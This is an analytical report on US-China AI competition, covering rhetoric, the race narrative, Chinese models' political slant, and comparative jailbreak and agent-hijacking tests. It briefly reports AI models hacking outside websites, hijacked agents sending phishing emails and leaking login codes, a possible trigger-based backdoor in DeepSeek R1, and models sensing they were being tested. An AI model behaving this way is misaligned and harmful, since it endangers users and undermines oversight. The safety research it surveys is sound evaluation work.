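The table assigns each statement to the claim it comes closest to.

| Speaker | Date | Main point | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance | February 2025 | Authoritarian regimes use AI for war, spying and propaganda | Hostile state use |
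| OpenAI | March 2025 | China is building authoritarian AI | Hostile state use |
| Lutnick | September 2025 | Relying on foreign AI is dangerous | Vulnerability to attack |
| Xi | July 2026 | Countries shouldn't overstretch national security | None |
| Chinese commerce ministry | July 2026 | Washington practices AI hegemonism | None |
| Chinese vulnerability database | By September 2026 | Claude has a backdoor | Vulnerability, or hostile use if deliberate |
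| Yuyuan Tantian | By September 2026 | Safety talks may be a form of containment | None |
| CCTV post | About September 2026 | Washington should audit its own companies | Few precautions |
| Bessent | September 2026 | China won't pause | Few precautions |
| House chairmen | November 2026 | Chinese models are insecure, easy to misuse and serve Beijing's strategy | Vulnerability, harmful requests and hostile state use |

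Escape from human control doesn't appear in the last column, although Beijing could have drawn attention to the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 that their internal models had hacked outside websites. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party probably sees a rushed American model as the most likely source of an uncontrollable AI, because the party believes it has its own companies under control. That fear would be reasonable, but the think tank is inferring it and quotes no Chinese official who holds it.

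The American statements in the table mostly attack Chinese AI, while the Chinese ones mostly attack American policy. One likely reason is that Washington needs to justify the restrictions it imposes and Beijing needs grounds for objecting to them.

### Studies of official and media language

A few prominent statements don't show how officials or journalists usually talk, and the systematic research covers only parts of the question. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, which means it groups passages from the transcripts by recurring ideas. One theme was "AI nationalism," the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. One speaker cautioned the senators against "adopting the Chinese model approach" to regulation. The hearings predate the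 alarm among American investors over DeepSeek's R1, so they don't show how the discussion has changed since.

Part of the regional difference in news coverage of AI has little to do with China. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared news stories about AI from around the world and found that North American outlets emphasized caution more than innovation or collaboration. This pattern was strongly associated with a general negativity in North American news. An alarming American article about DeepSeek may therefore partly reflect that general negativity.

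A 2024 content analysis by Van Noort found that Chinese state-aligned media cover AI with national pride and optimism and almost never mention risk, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes. This optimism about AI can coexist with hostile coverage of the United States. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) cites a 2024 overview by Carothers that identified eight recurring frames in China's anti-American messaging, including American decline and Chinese benevolence.

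The Chinese and American experts and officials who worry most about AI sound more alike. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from senior academics, company leaders and policymakers. For China, Wasil and Durgin searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and then for related terms such as "existential risk." People in both countries described AI that escapes control or improves itself explosively. The search looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks, and Wasil and Durgin say it was not meant to be systematic, so it shows that such views exist in both countries but not how common they are.

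None of these studies counted how often officials in each country call the other's AI dangerous, so any claim that one government does it more is based on impressions.

### The race narrative

The *race narrative* is the story that the United States and China are competing for a decisive lead in AI that only one can win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the reasoning behind its strongest version the "dominance doctrine." According to this doctrine, once AI can automate most AI research, the leading country's progress speeds up and its lead grows. That country uses its lead to develop new weapons and defenses, and eventually it can disable its rivals' forces with little harm to itself.

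On this view, a small lead could matter. If China is six months behind and automated research makes progress ten times as fast, the leader would make five years' worth of ordinary progress in those six months. The argument is much weaker if China can copy the new models or steal the research, or if shortages of chips and electricity limit the speedup. It also assumes that the leader can control what it builds.

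American fears of such a race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. Around that time, general worries about the misuse of advanced AI turned into worries about China in particular, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

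In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputed the claim that China was already racing to gain lasting dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He concluded that this narrative was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He did not deny that the two countries compete, and he accepted that AI might one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

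China's AI+ Initiative, the government's most detailed AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI in industry, according to Transformer. The state also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a national attempt to build AGI would probably require. Investment is also much smaller than in the United States. Zhipu raised about $2 billion through its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

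Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research. They note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A government that believed the winner of the AI race would rule the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips.

### The case that the competition is real

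People who take the rivalry seriously can also cite Chinese plans. The 2017 plan set a national goal and a target date. In its instruction on open-source AI, the State Council sought influence abroad. According to the House chairmen, state investment funds and state-owned shareholders support developers that sell at a loss. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a broad national effort that combines industrial policy, large technology companies and a big scientific workforce.

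On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* (Kennedy, 2025), a speech by the director of an institute for strategic competition, points to Chinese laws that compel companies to share sensitive data with the state and conceal that they have done so. It also cites "civil-military fusion," Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) argues that China can threaten the American lead with cheaper, open models, without building the best one.

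These facts show that China wants to lead in AI, supports its companies and expects military benefits, but not that it is racing to superintelligence. China could want to sell the world's cheapest customer service software and equip its army with AI without believing that one breakthrough will decide everything. Distillation is also better suited to catching up cheaply than to overtaking, because it requires a more advanced model to copy.

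But Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument has become weaker since he made it. China's March 2026 five-year plan says, in cautious terms, that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. Xiao notes that DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Z.ai have both recently discussed AGI in public. Public plans are also imperfect evidence, because a government that was racing might not announce it. The two countries seem to be competing hard for markets, military uses and influence, but the case that the Chinese state is deliberately racing to superintelligence still seems weak.

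### Who gains from each portrayal

Warnings about Chinese AI give American companies a general argument against regulation. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website saying the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs many AI companies, paid for the site. Defense contractors also gain customers from these warnings. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while seeking Pentagon work, and Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the idea of an AI arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government support.

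Anthropic and Nvidia favor different policies, and each describes the AI race in a way that makes America's interest match its own. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China, which would slow some of its competitors. Nvidia sells those chips and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

The Chinese side also benefits from its claims. The claim that Claude has a backdoor gives customers a reason to buy Qwen, and suspicion of Nvidia helps Chinese chipmakers. Accusing the United States of hegemonism portrays Moonshot as a victim and draws attention away from whether it copied Fable 5. Describing safety talks as mere containment gives Beijing an excuse to refuse inspections that might embarrass its developers.

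The critics have interests and loyalties too. The Transformer article's writer co-wrote a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the same subject, so the article doesn't independently confirm his argument. The article discloses that the site's main funder also funded two of the research organizations that influenced President Biden's chip policy. Xiao, who works at a Chinese state university, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before talks, which would mostly restrain Washington. She argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that AI development depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source work that cross borders. This is true, but it also serves the interests of a country under export controls.

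None of this makes any of them wrong. A person who profits from a claim would probably make it whether or not it was true, so hearing it should change a listener's mind very little in either direction. Suppose a listener starts at 50 percent, and a lobbyist would make the claim 90 percent of the time when it is true and 80 percent of the time when it is false. Hearing it should raise the listener's estimate to about 53 percent. If the speaker would instead lose by the claim, and would make it 50 percent of the time when it is true but only 5 percent of the time when it is false, the estimate should rise to about 91 percent. Xiao's criticism that Beijing has published no clear agenda for the talks deserves some of this extra weight.

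Readers can also check the evidence for a claim, whatever the speaker's motives. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete, according to Transformer. One official later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch. The House chairmen also want something from their audience, but another laboratory can check the evidence by downloading Zhipu's model, spending the $4,400 and counting how many requests the model refuses.

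## The argument that Chinese AI is unsafe because it is Chinese

The House chairmen listed many faults in Chinese models, but their list doesn't show that China's political system causes them. Daniel Remler tried to show that it does in *Red Lines* (2026). Remler led AI policy in an office of the US State Department before he joined the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He granted that some risks come with any capable AI that lacks adequate safeguards, but argued that the most significant ones come from the political system that builds and uses Chinese AI.

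His argument has five steps:

1. The Chinese party-state can compel any company to serve it.
2. Its AI rules protect the party's political control, not safety in the Western sense.
3. Chinese models carry party ideology and flaws that attackers can exploit.
4. Open weights and low prices spread those models around the world.
5. The danger of Chinese AI therefore comes mainly from the political system.

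Remler sorts the dangers by the kind of power they give the Communist Party and by how they arise. Some come from the party's own use of AI, and others from the spread of Chinese models abroad, which he thinks helps the party "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger."

| Kind of power | The party uses AI itself | Chinese AI spreads abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic (physical force) | The army improves its planning, weapons and cyber operations | Hostile states and armed groups get capable models with weak safeguards |
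| Cognitive (beliefs and perceptions) | The state automates surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Foreign users get party-friendly answers and may expose their data |
| Economic and technological | Chinese industry becomes more productive and self-sufficient | Foreign companies and governments come to depend on Chinese suppliers |

Remler also wants officials to judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. A model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself is a threat even if an American model is better. That is right, but it applies equally to an open-weight model from OpenAI or Mistral, so the case against Chinese AI in particular has to rest on the claims about the party.

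### What the law can make companies do

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" intelligence work. A cybersecurity law requires companies to cooperate with the security services, and rules from 2021 require companies to report software flaws to the authorities before making them public. Remler concludes that any Chinese company can serve as an instrument of state power, and that none has the legal basis or political room to refuse.

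These laws are good evidence of what Beijing could make a company do, but only weak evidence of what any company has done. They are consistent with DeepSeek receiving an order from an intelligence agency every week, or never having received one.

For censorship, there is plenty of evidence of actual orders. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes 718 leaked directives that the authorities sent to one video platform, LeTV, between 2017 and 2020. Companies also help the Communist Party openly. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alibaba developed an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, reportedly in coordination with the party's Publicity Department.

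There is some evidence that Chinese AI companies have worked on influence campaigns. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm with military and intelligence clients, describe a DeepSeek-powered system that built psychological profiles and ran campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. DeepSeek may not have known, since GoLaxy could have downloaded the model. In a case more closely tied to a developer, the Australian security firm CyberCX identified a Zhipu researcher using AI to control thousands of social media accounts aimed at Americans. Remler cites both cases, but neither shows that the state ordered a developer to do anything.

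The evidence that Beijing spies on foreigners through AI developers is even weaker. The security firm Feroot found links in DeepSeek's login page to the infrastructure of China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Those links could carry user data to the state, but they don't show that an intelligence officer has read any. The leading Chinese developers say they will comply with "lawful" government requests for data, and Remler points out that the companies can't appeal such requests to an independent court.

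The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, because an order to hand over data would probably be kept secret. A law firm that sends its clients' files to DeepSeek's servers therefore has to plan for what the Chinese government could demand.

### Military use

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) posts many of its purchasing notices online, and these notices provide most of the public evidence of military use. In 2025 Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated use of DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents over six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek. BusinessWorld reported that Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*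 describes similar requests for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

The House chairmen's November report added specific cases. In a July 10 notice, the PLA sought DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network where soldiers practice attacks, and asked that the model support "intelligent penetration." An October 2024 notice called for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) notes that the committees had no example of the military using DeepSeek in a real operation.

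A purchasing notice shows what a unit wanted, but the software may have arrived late, worked badly or never arrived. Remler thinks current Chinese models are good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning, but not ready for weapons, which can't wait for a distant server to respond and have little power to run a large model on board.

It is also hard to tell from the notices whether the developers cooperated. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 suppliers of AI goods and services to the PLA and found that close to three-quarters reported no state ownership. Those suppliers won 764 contracts. Remler takes this as a sign that AI developers are increasingly implicated in Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion. But a supplier may be a small contractor that installs somebody else's model, and CSET found it unclear whether the policy caused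 the trend.

The PLA and China's defense industry have very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI too, according to the security company Recorded Future (2025). Military use of a model therefore does not by itself make its developer part of the PLA.

Evidence about the companies' own military ties is more relevant. *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and the search company Baidu to its list of companies it says support the Chinese military, which already included Tencent. *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the New York Times reported in November that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory with military ties. Alibaba called this "groundless." The House committees also said that people associated with a military cyber intelligence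 unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees concluded, with "moderate confidence," that Zhipu and the unit were in contact through these visits, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

This evidence makes a good case that the PLA wants Chinese commercial models and is trying them out. The case that the developers are helping is weaker, with Zhipu the most worrying example. Remler also cites prompts, leaked from a server linked to Baidu, instructing models to sort online content into 38 categories for monitoring public opinion, a use that threatens Chinese citizens first.

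### Rules that serve the party

Remler calls China's AI rules "an instrument of political control." This is largely true, since the regulator's 2025 standards put political content first among the risks they list. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to those standards, according to the China Media Project.

But Remler's report contains a counterexample. He complains that no Chinese developer's technical paper mentions testing for biological risks, although Chinese regulations nominally require safeguards against them. A rule against helping people make pathogens is a safety rule in the Western sense, even if nobody enforces it. His evidence supports a claim about priorities and enforcement, but not the claim that the rules have no other purpose.

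### Measuring political alignment

CAISI has published the most widely cited measurements of how far Chinese models follow the party line. It asked models about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, including the Tiananmen Square massacre and China's invasion of Vietnam in the 1970s. Each model's score is the average percentage of party talking points that its answers agree with. CAISI ran the models on computers it controlled, so the scores reflect the weights rather than any filter on the developer's website.

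| Model | Released | Score in Chinese | Score in English | CAISI report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 9.3% | 0.9% | September 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 25.7% | 15.9% | September 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 12% | 5% | September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | About 26% | 7% | December 2025 |

American models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent in the September report. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

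Remler says that Chinese models become more aligned with the party as they get newer and better. The increase from R1 to R1-0528 fits that claim. But V3.1 came out later and scored less than half as high as R1-0528, according to the figures in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Remler extends the trend to Kimi K2 Thinking, but CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then and warned that the two reports' scores weren't directly comparable. CAISI also found Kimi only minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic.

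A larger test from October 2026 makes the trend look even less regular. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports the results of asking models from several countries hundreds of political questions for the testing company Vals AI. Ozerov counted an answer as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government in ways a Western liberal would find too favorable, or sided with government authority on a question of values. DeepSeek's old R1 ranks as the most pro-China model in his chart, ahead of every newer Chinese model. When he asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and said that the United Nations and others had documented the violations extensively.

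Ozerov also found that the same model's answers changed with the setting. Chinese models favored Beijing more when asked in Chinese than in English. They generally favored Beijing less when told they were working for a company in the United States, and apparently also when run as coding agents. Forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially, and more models then seemed to detect that they were being tested.

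The choice of questions also affects the results. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and got balanced answers only 17 to 41 percent of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). This looks much worse than CAISI's 26 percent partly because Aleph Alpha chose topics that the models tend to avoid and counted refusals and evasions, as well as propaganda, as failures.

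*Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, by Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service, bases its conclusion on a few examples. The service's officers asked DeepSeek about Russia's attack on Ukraine without mentioning China, and about 80 percent of the answer consisted of Chinese talking points. In an answer about the Donbas, one sentence began with "We believe," as a Chinese government spokesperson's might. DeepSeek also refused to say whether Russia had committed crimes in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where many civilians died in 2022. It was more neutral about older events, such as Estonia's return to independence in 1991.

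The Estonian examples show that the slant can affect subjects unrelated to Taiwan or Tiananmen. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, cites two other European studies that found the same. But the service doesn't describe a systematic sample or scoring method, so its examples don't show how often this happens. They also don't show whether the slant comes from the model or the website around it. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* explains that registered Chinese chatbots probably have both political training in the model and a keyword filter on top, and a user can't easily tell which one blocked an answer.

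Some of the slant comes from state-scripted text in the training data. Waight and colleagues compared a large public collection of Chinese web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and found matches in 1.64 percent of the documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. They then gave a version of Meta's Llama 2 additional training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 examples, its answers were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time.

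American companies train on web text too, and Waight and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 described China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Ozerov found the same effect in newer American models, though the difference between languages was much larger in Chinese ones. So the party shapes what models say, as Remler argues, but it affects American models as well as Chinese ones.

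### Cheap and everywhere

Chinese models have clearly spread. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that 39 percent of the new customized models on Hugging Face, the main site for open models, in the first half of 2025 were based on Alibaba's Qwen family. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open models "unavoidable." Not every Chinese release succeeds, though. One month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many downloads as OpenAI's gpt-oss had one month after its own.

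The claim about low prices is getting weaker. Remler found that the three most-used models on one platform in early 2026 were Chinese and cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as American ones. But a cheap model can need more attempts to finish a job. In CAISI's 2025 tests, GPT-5-mini did about as well as DeepSeek V3.1 and cost 35 percent less on average. In autumn 2026, Moonshot priced Kimi K3.1 Pro the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison 2026).

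Remler would worry about dependence whatever the models cost. He accepts that a start-up can switch models with modest effort, but thinks a large company or ministry can't once it has trained its staff and built its software around one. The Chinese state encourages the spread of these models, but companies also have commercial reasons to publish them, as Meta once did.

### What buyers can remove from open weights

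A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers keeps its data out of China and knows which model it is using. A customer of a Chinese online service can't check whether the developer has replaced the model or altered its answers. Remler accepts all this but denies that local hosting contains the danger. He cites, for example, research showing that a DeepSeek model hosted by Microsoft still followed Chinese censorship on Taiwan and Tiananmen.

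The next step is to retrain the model on better answers. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen were less pro-China than the originals, but that the old slant could still "creep out." Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove the influence of particular training documents without making the model worse.

Engineers can also edit the weights directly to stop a model from refusing. That would help when DeepSeek refuses to discuss Xi, but the same edit may remove refusals to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also wouldn't correct answers that are fluent but wrong, and Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models seldom refuse political questions and instead endorse the official position.

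Finding a deliberate backdoor is the hardest job. Nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code, so inspectors have to try inputs and watch for odd results, which sometimes works. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This may be a side effect of political training rather than sabotage. But CrowdStrike found the pattern only because it thought to compare prompts with and without those topics, and a saboteur would choose a trigger that nobody would think to test.

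These remaining risks matter little in a hotel chatbot, but the slant matters more to a news organization, and the backdoor to an army.

### Whether the danger comes from the system

Even if all of Remler's premises were true, his conclusion would also require that the political system causes the flaws and makes them dangerous. One way to test this is to imagine an American model with the same scores.

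CAISI found DeepSeek's agents 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions. A thief could exploit an equally vulnerable American agent just as easily, and buyers should judge it the same way. Remler himself notes that American open-weight models share some of the weaknesses he describes.

Refusals are harder to interpret. In *Model Audit*, an update on Waight and colleagues' project website, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent of political prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent, yet few people would take Gemini's rate as proof that the US government had censored it. A study by Meta's Oversight Board also found that ten leading models, some from outside China, refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14 percent for more permissive ones. But models with similar refusal rates can still refuse different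 things. When HRIC asked Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi, the model suggested changing the subject, though it gave a direct and detailed reply when asked to evaluate Donald Trump. A model that will evaluate other leaders but not its own country's is probably following that country's rules, rather than being cautious about leaders in general.

Even when Chinese and American models have identical scores, different people may learn about their flaws first. Chinese companies must report flaws to the authorities before publishing them, so Chinese intelligence could learn how to attack Qwen before its American users know about the flaw. This is Remler's best argument for treating the same flaw differently in a Chinese model. The argument is weaker for open models than for closed ones, since American security researchers can download Qwen and look for the flaw themselves.

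The other test is whether a danger persists when models and practices change. Some of the flaws have not persisted. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model harder to hijack than other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. If Z.ai can fix a weakness under the same government and laws, the government didn't make that weakness unavoidable. Political slant also varies among Chinese developers and from one release to the next, although the developers all answer to the same regulator.

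The state has kept its power over companies through all these releases, and better engineering would not reduce it. On this point, Remler is right that the danger comes from the system.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government also pressures its AI companies. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect the military from untrustworthy suppliers. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

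The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. American officials similarly complain that Chinese developers could alter a model their customers depend on. By that reasoning, a downloaded copy of Qwen is in one respect safer than a model its developer still runs, because Alibaba can't change the copy and could only have hidden something in it before the download.

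The American military has also used American AI in war. According to Remler, Claude reportedly helped with targeting in Iran in 2026, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. He presents this as a preview of what the PLA could do, but an Iranian official could reasonably cite it as evidence that American AI is dangerous because it is American.

Remler would reply that American companies work under the rule of law, and the dispute partly supports him. Anthropic publicly said no to its own government and sued. It won once, in August, when a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Reporters covered the case, voters can punish the officials responsible, and Anthropic kept releasing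 new models while it was in court. Zhipu would be very unlikely to sue the PLA over how it uses GLM, and a Chinese newspaper would be very unlikely to cover the trial.

These protections do more for Americans than for foreigners. Foreigners can't vote in American elections, and the limit on surveillance that Anthropic asked for covered Americans. A French ministry choosing between Claude and Qwen would be relying on a foreign government's restraint either way. It would have better reasons to trust the American government, because it could read about the abuses and watch judges rule on them. American courts would reassure a Chinese ministry much less, because it would be the likely target.

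So Remler's argument holds up on Beijing's power over companies. Beijing can order a developer to cooperate, the developer has no independent court to appeal to, and outsiders might never find out. That is a good reason to keep sensitive data off services that Chinese companies run, and to keep Chinese models out of weapons and intelligence systems. The political slant in many Chinese models is also an effect of party rule, though it varies widely and American models show some of it. Buyers should check each model individually for the other flaws, and reject American models that have them too.

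## Security flaws and weak safeguards in Chinese and American models

In January 2025, researchers from the American network equipment maker Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1. The model complied with all 50, Fortune (2025) reported, while OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26 percent. The comparison also included models from Meta, Google and Anthropic, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*.

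R1 was Chinese, but it was also open-weight and came from a company much smaller than OpenAI or Google. Any of these facts might explain the result, or DeepSeek may have cared less about safeguards. Testers have since examined enough models from both countries to begin distinguishing between these explanations.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. To test for hijacking, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login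 details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models (both comparisons are from CAISI's summary).

A ratio of 12 doesn't show how often the attacks worked, since 12 percent against 1 percent gives the same ratio as 48 against 4. Press accounts of the full report give some of the rates. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Rates as high as DeepSeek's would have been a serious problem for a company that let one of these agents read its email.

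The American models CAISI tested all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which do better than other American developers in most of the tests described below. CAISI left out Google's and Meta's models, as well as xAI's Grok, an omission Hansen (2025) pointed out. The only American open-weight model it tested was gpt-oss. CAISI's summary gives one combined jailbreak figure for the American models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss compared with DeepSeek.

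That omission matters to the test's harshest critic, Hartford. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the test a political "hit piece" and complained that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama or Mistral. CAISI had tested one other open model, contrary to what he implied, but he was right that one is too few. He also wrote that gpt-oss-120b is very easy to jailbreak, without giving a figure. Hartford makes uncensored models, so he has reason to play down the value of safeguards, but he accepted CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and attributed it to less spending on safety training.

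DeepSeek's own tests support part of his argument. According to a news summary on the Longterm Wiki, DeepSeek found that open models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks, with R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 the most at risk. The company had little reason to invent a result that reflects badly on its own model.

### Open models compared with each other

A fairer test of nationality would compare only open-weight models, as Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) did for Cisco in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They tested eight models from three countries. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then used another model to hold longer conversations that began innocently and gradually turned harmful. The table gives the percentage of attacks that worked.

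| Model | Country | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | France | 22.0 | 92.8 |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | United States | 16.7 | 87.0 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | China | 12.7 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18.1 | 79.7 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | United States | 6.4 | 54.2 |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5-Air | China | 7.4 | 48.4 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | United States | 6.4 | 39.7 |
| Google Gemma 3-1B | United States | 15.3 | 25.9 |

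In Cisco's tests, single-prompt attacks succeeded at nearly the same average rate against the Chinese models (12.7 percent) and the American ones (11.2 percent). In longer conversations, the averages were 71 and 52 percent. Much of that gap comes from Gemma 3-1B, a tiny American model that may sometimes have been too weak to give a harmful answer. Without it, the American average rises to 60 percent. With only three or four models on each side, the remaining 11-point gap could easily be due to Cisco's choice of models.

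Chang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the developers' priorities. Meta expects the companies that use Llama to add their own protections. Mistral stated that Large-2 has no moderation mechanisms. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft wrote that they had taken steps against malicious retraining. The technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't mention safety or security. Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, but Mistral, which is French, had the worst scores. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it gains from alarming results, but it would gain whichever country's models did badly.

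In Cisco's test, single-prompt attacks succeeded against DeepSeek's V3.1 18 percent of the time, while CAISI reported a 94 percent success rate against R1-0528. The difference probably comes more from the attacks than from the models. Cisco averaged results over many techniques, including some that seldom work, while CAISI's figure came from one that worked very well. Attack success rates from different tests therefore can't be compared directly.

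### What Chinese testers found

The Chinese state has tested for similar weaknesses. In July 2025 CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, graded 15 models. It rated two high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one controllable, even though it exists partly to help the industry.

CAICT published the grades without saying which model got which. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, reports that CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, and companies may be more willing if a bad grade won't embarrass them. But anonymous grades don't help a hospital choose between DeepSeek and Qwen, and nobody can check them against CAISI's findings. After reviewing three Chinese safety evaluations, ChinAI singled out CAICT's for its regular updates. The 2026 round adds tests, including one of how independently AI writes code.

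University researchers have been more willing to name models. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven American and Chinese systems, including two that generate images. Ma works at Fudan University in Shanghai, but the team ranked an American model, GPT-5.2, first. It stayed safe 82 percent of the time under the worst attacks, according to XSafeAI's project page, *A Safety Report*. The two weakest language models under attack were Doubao 1.8, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Every model did much worse under attack than on standard safety questions.

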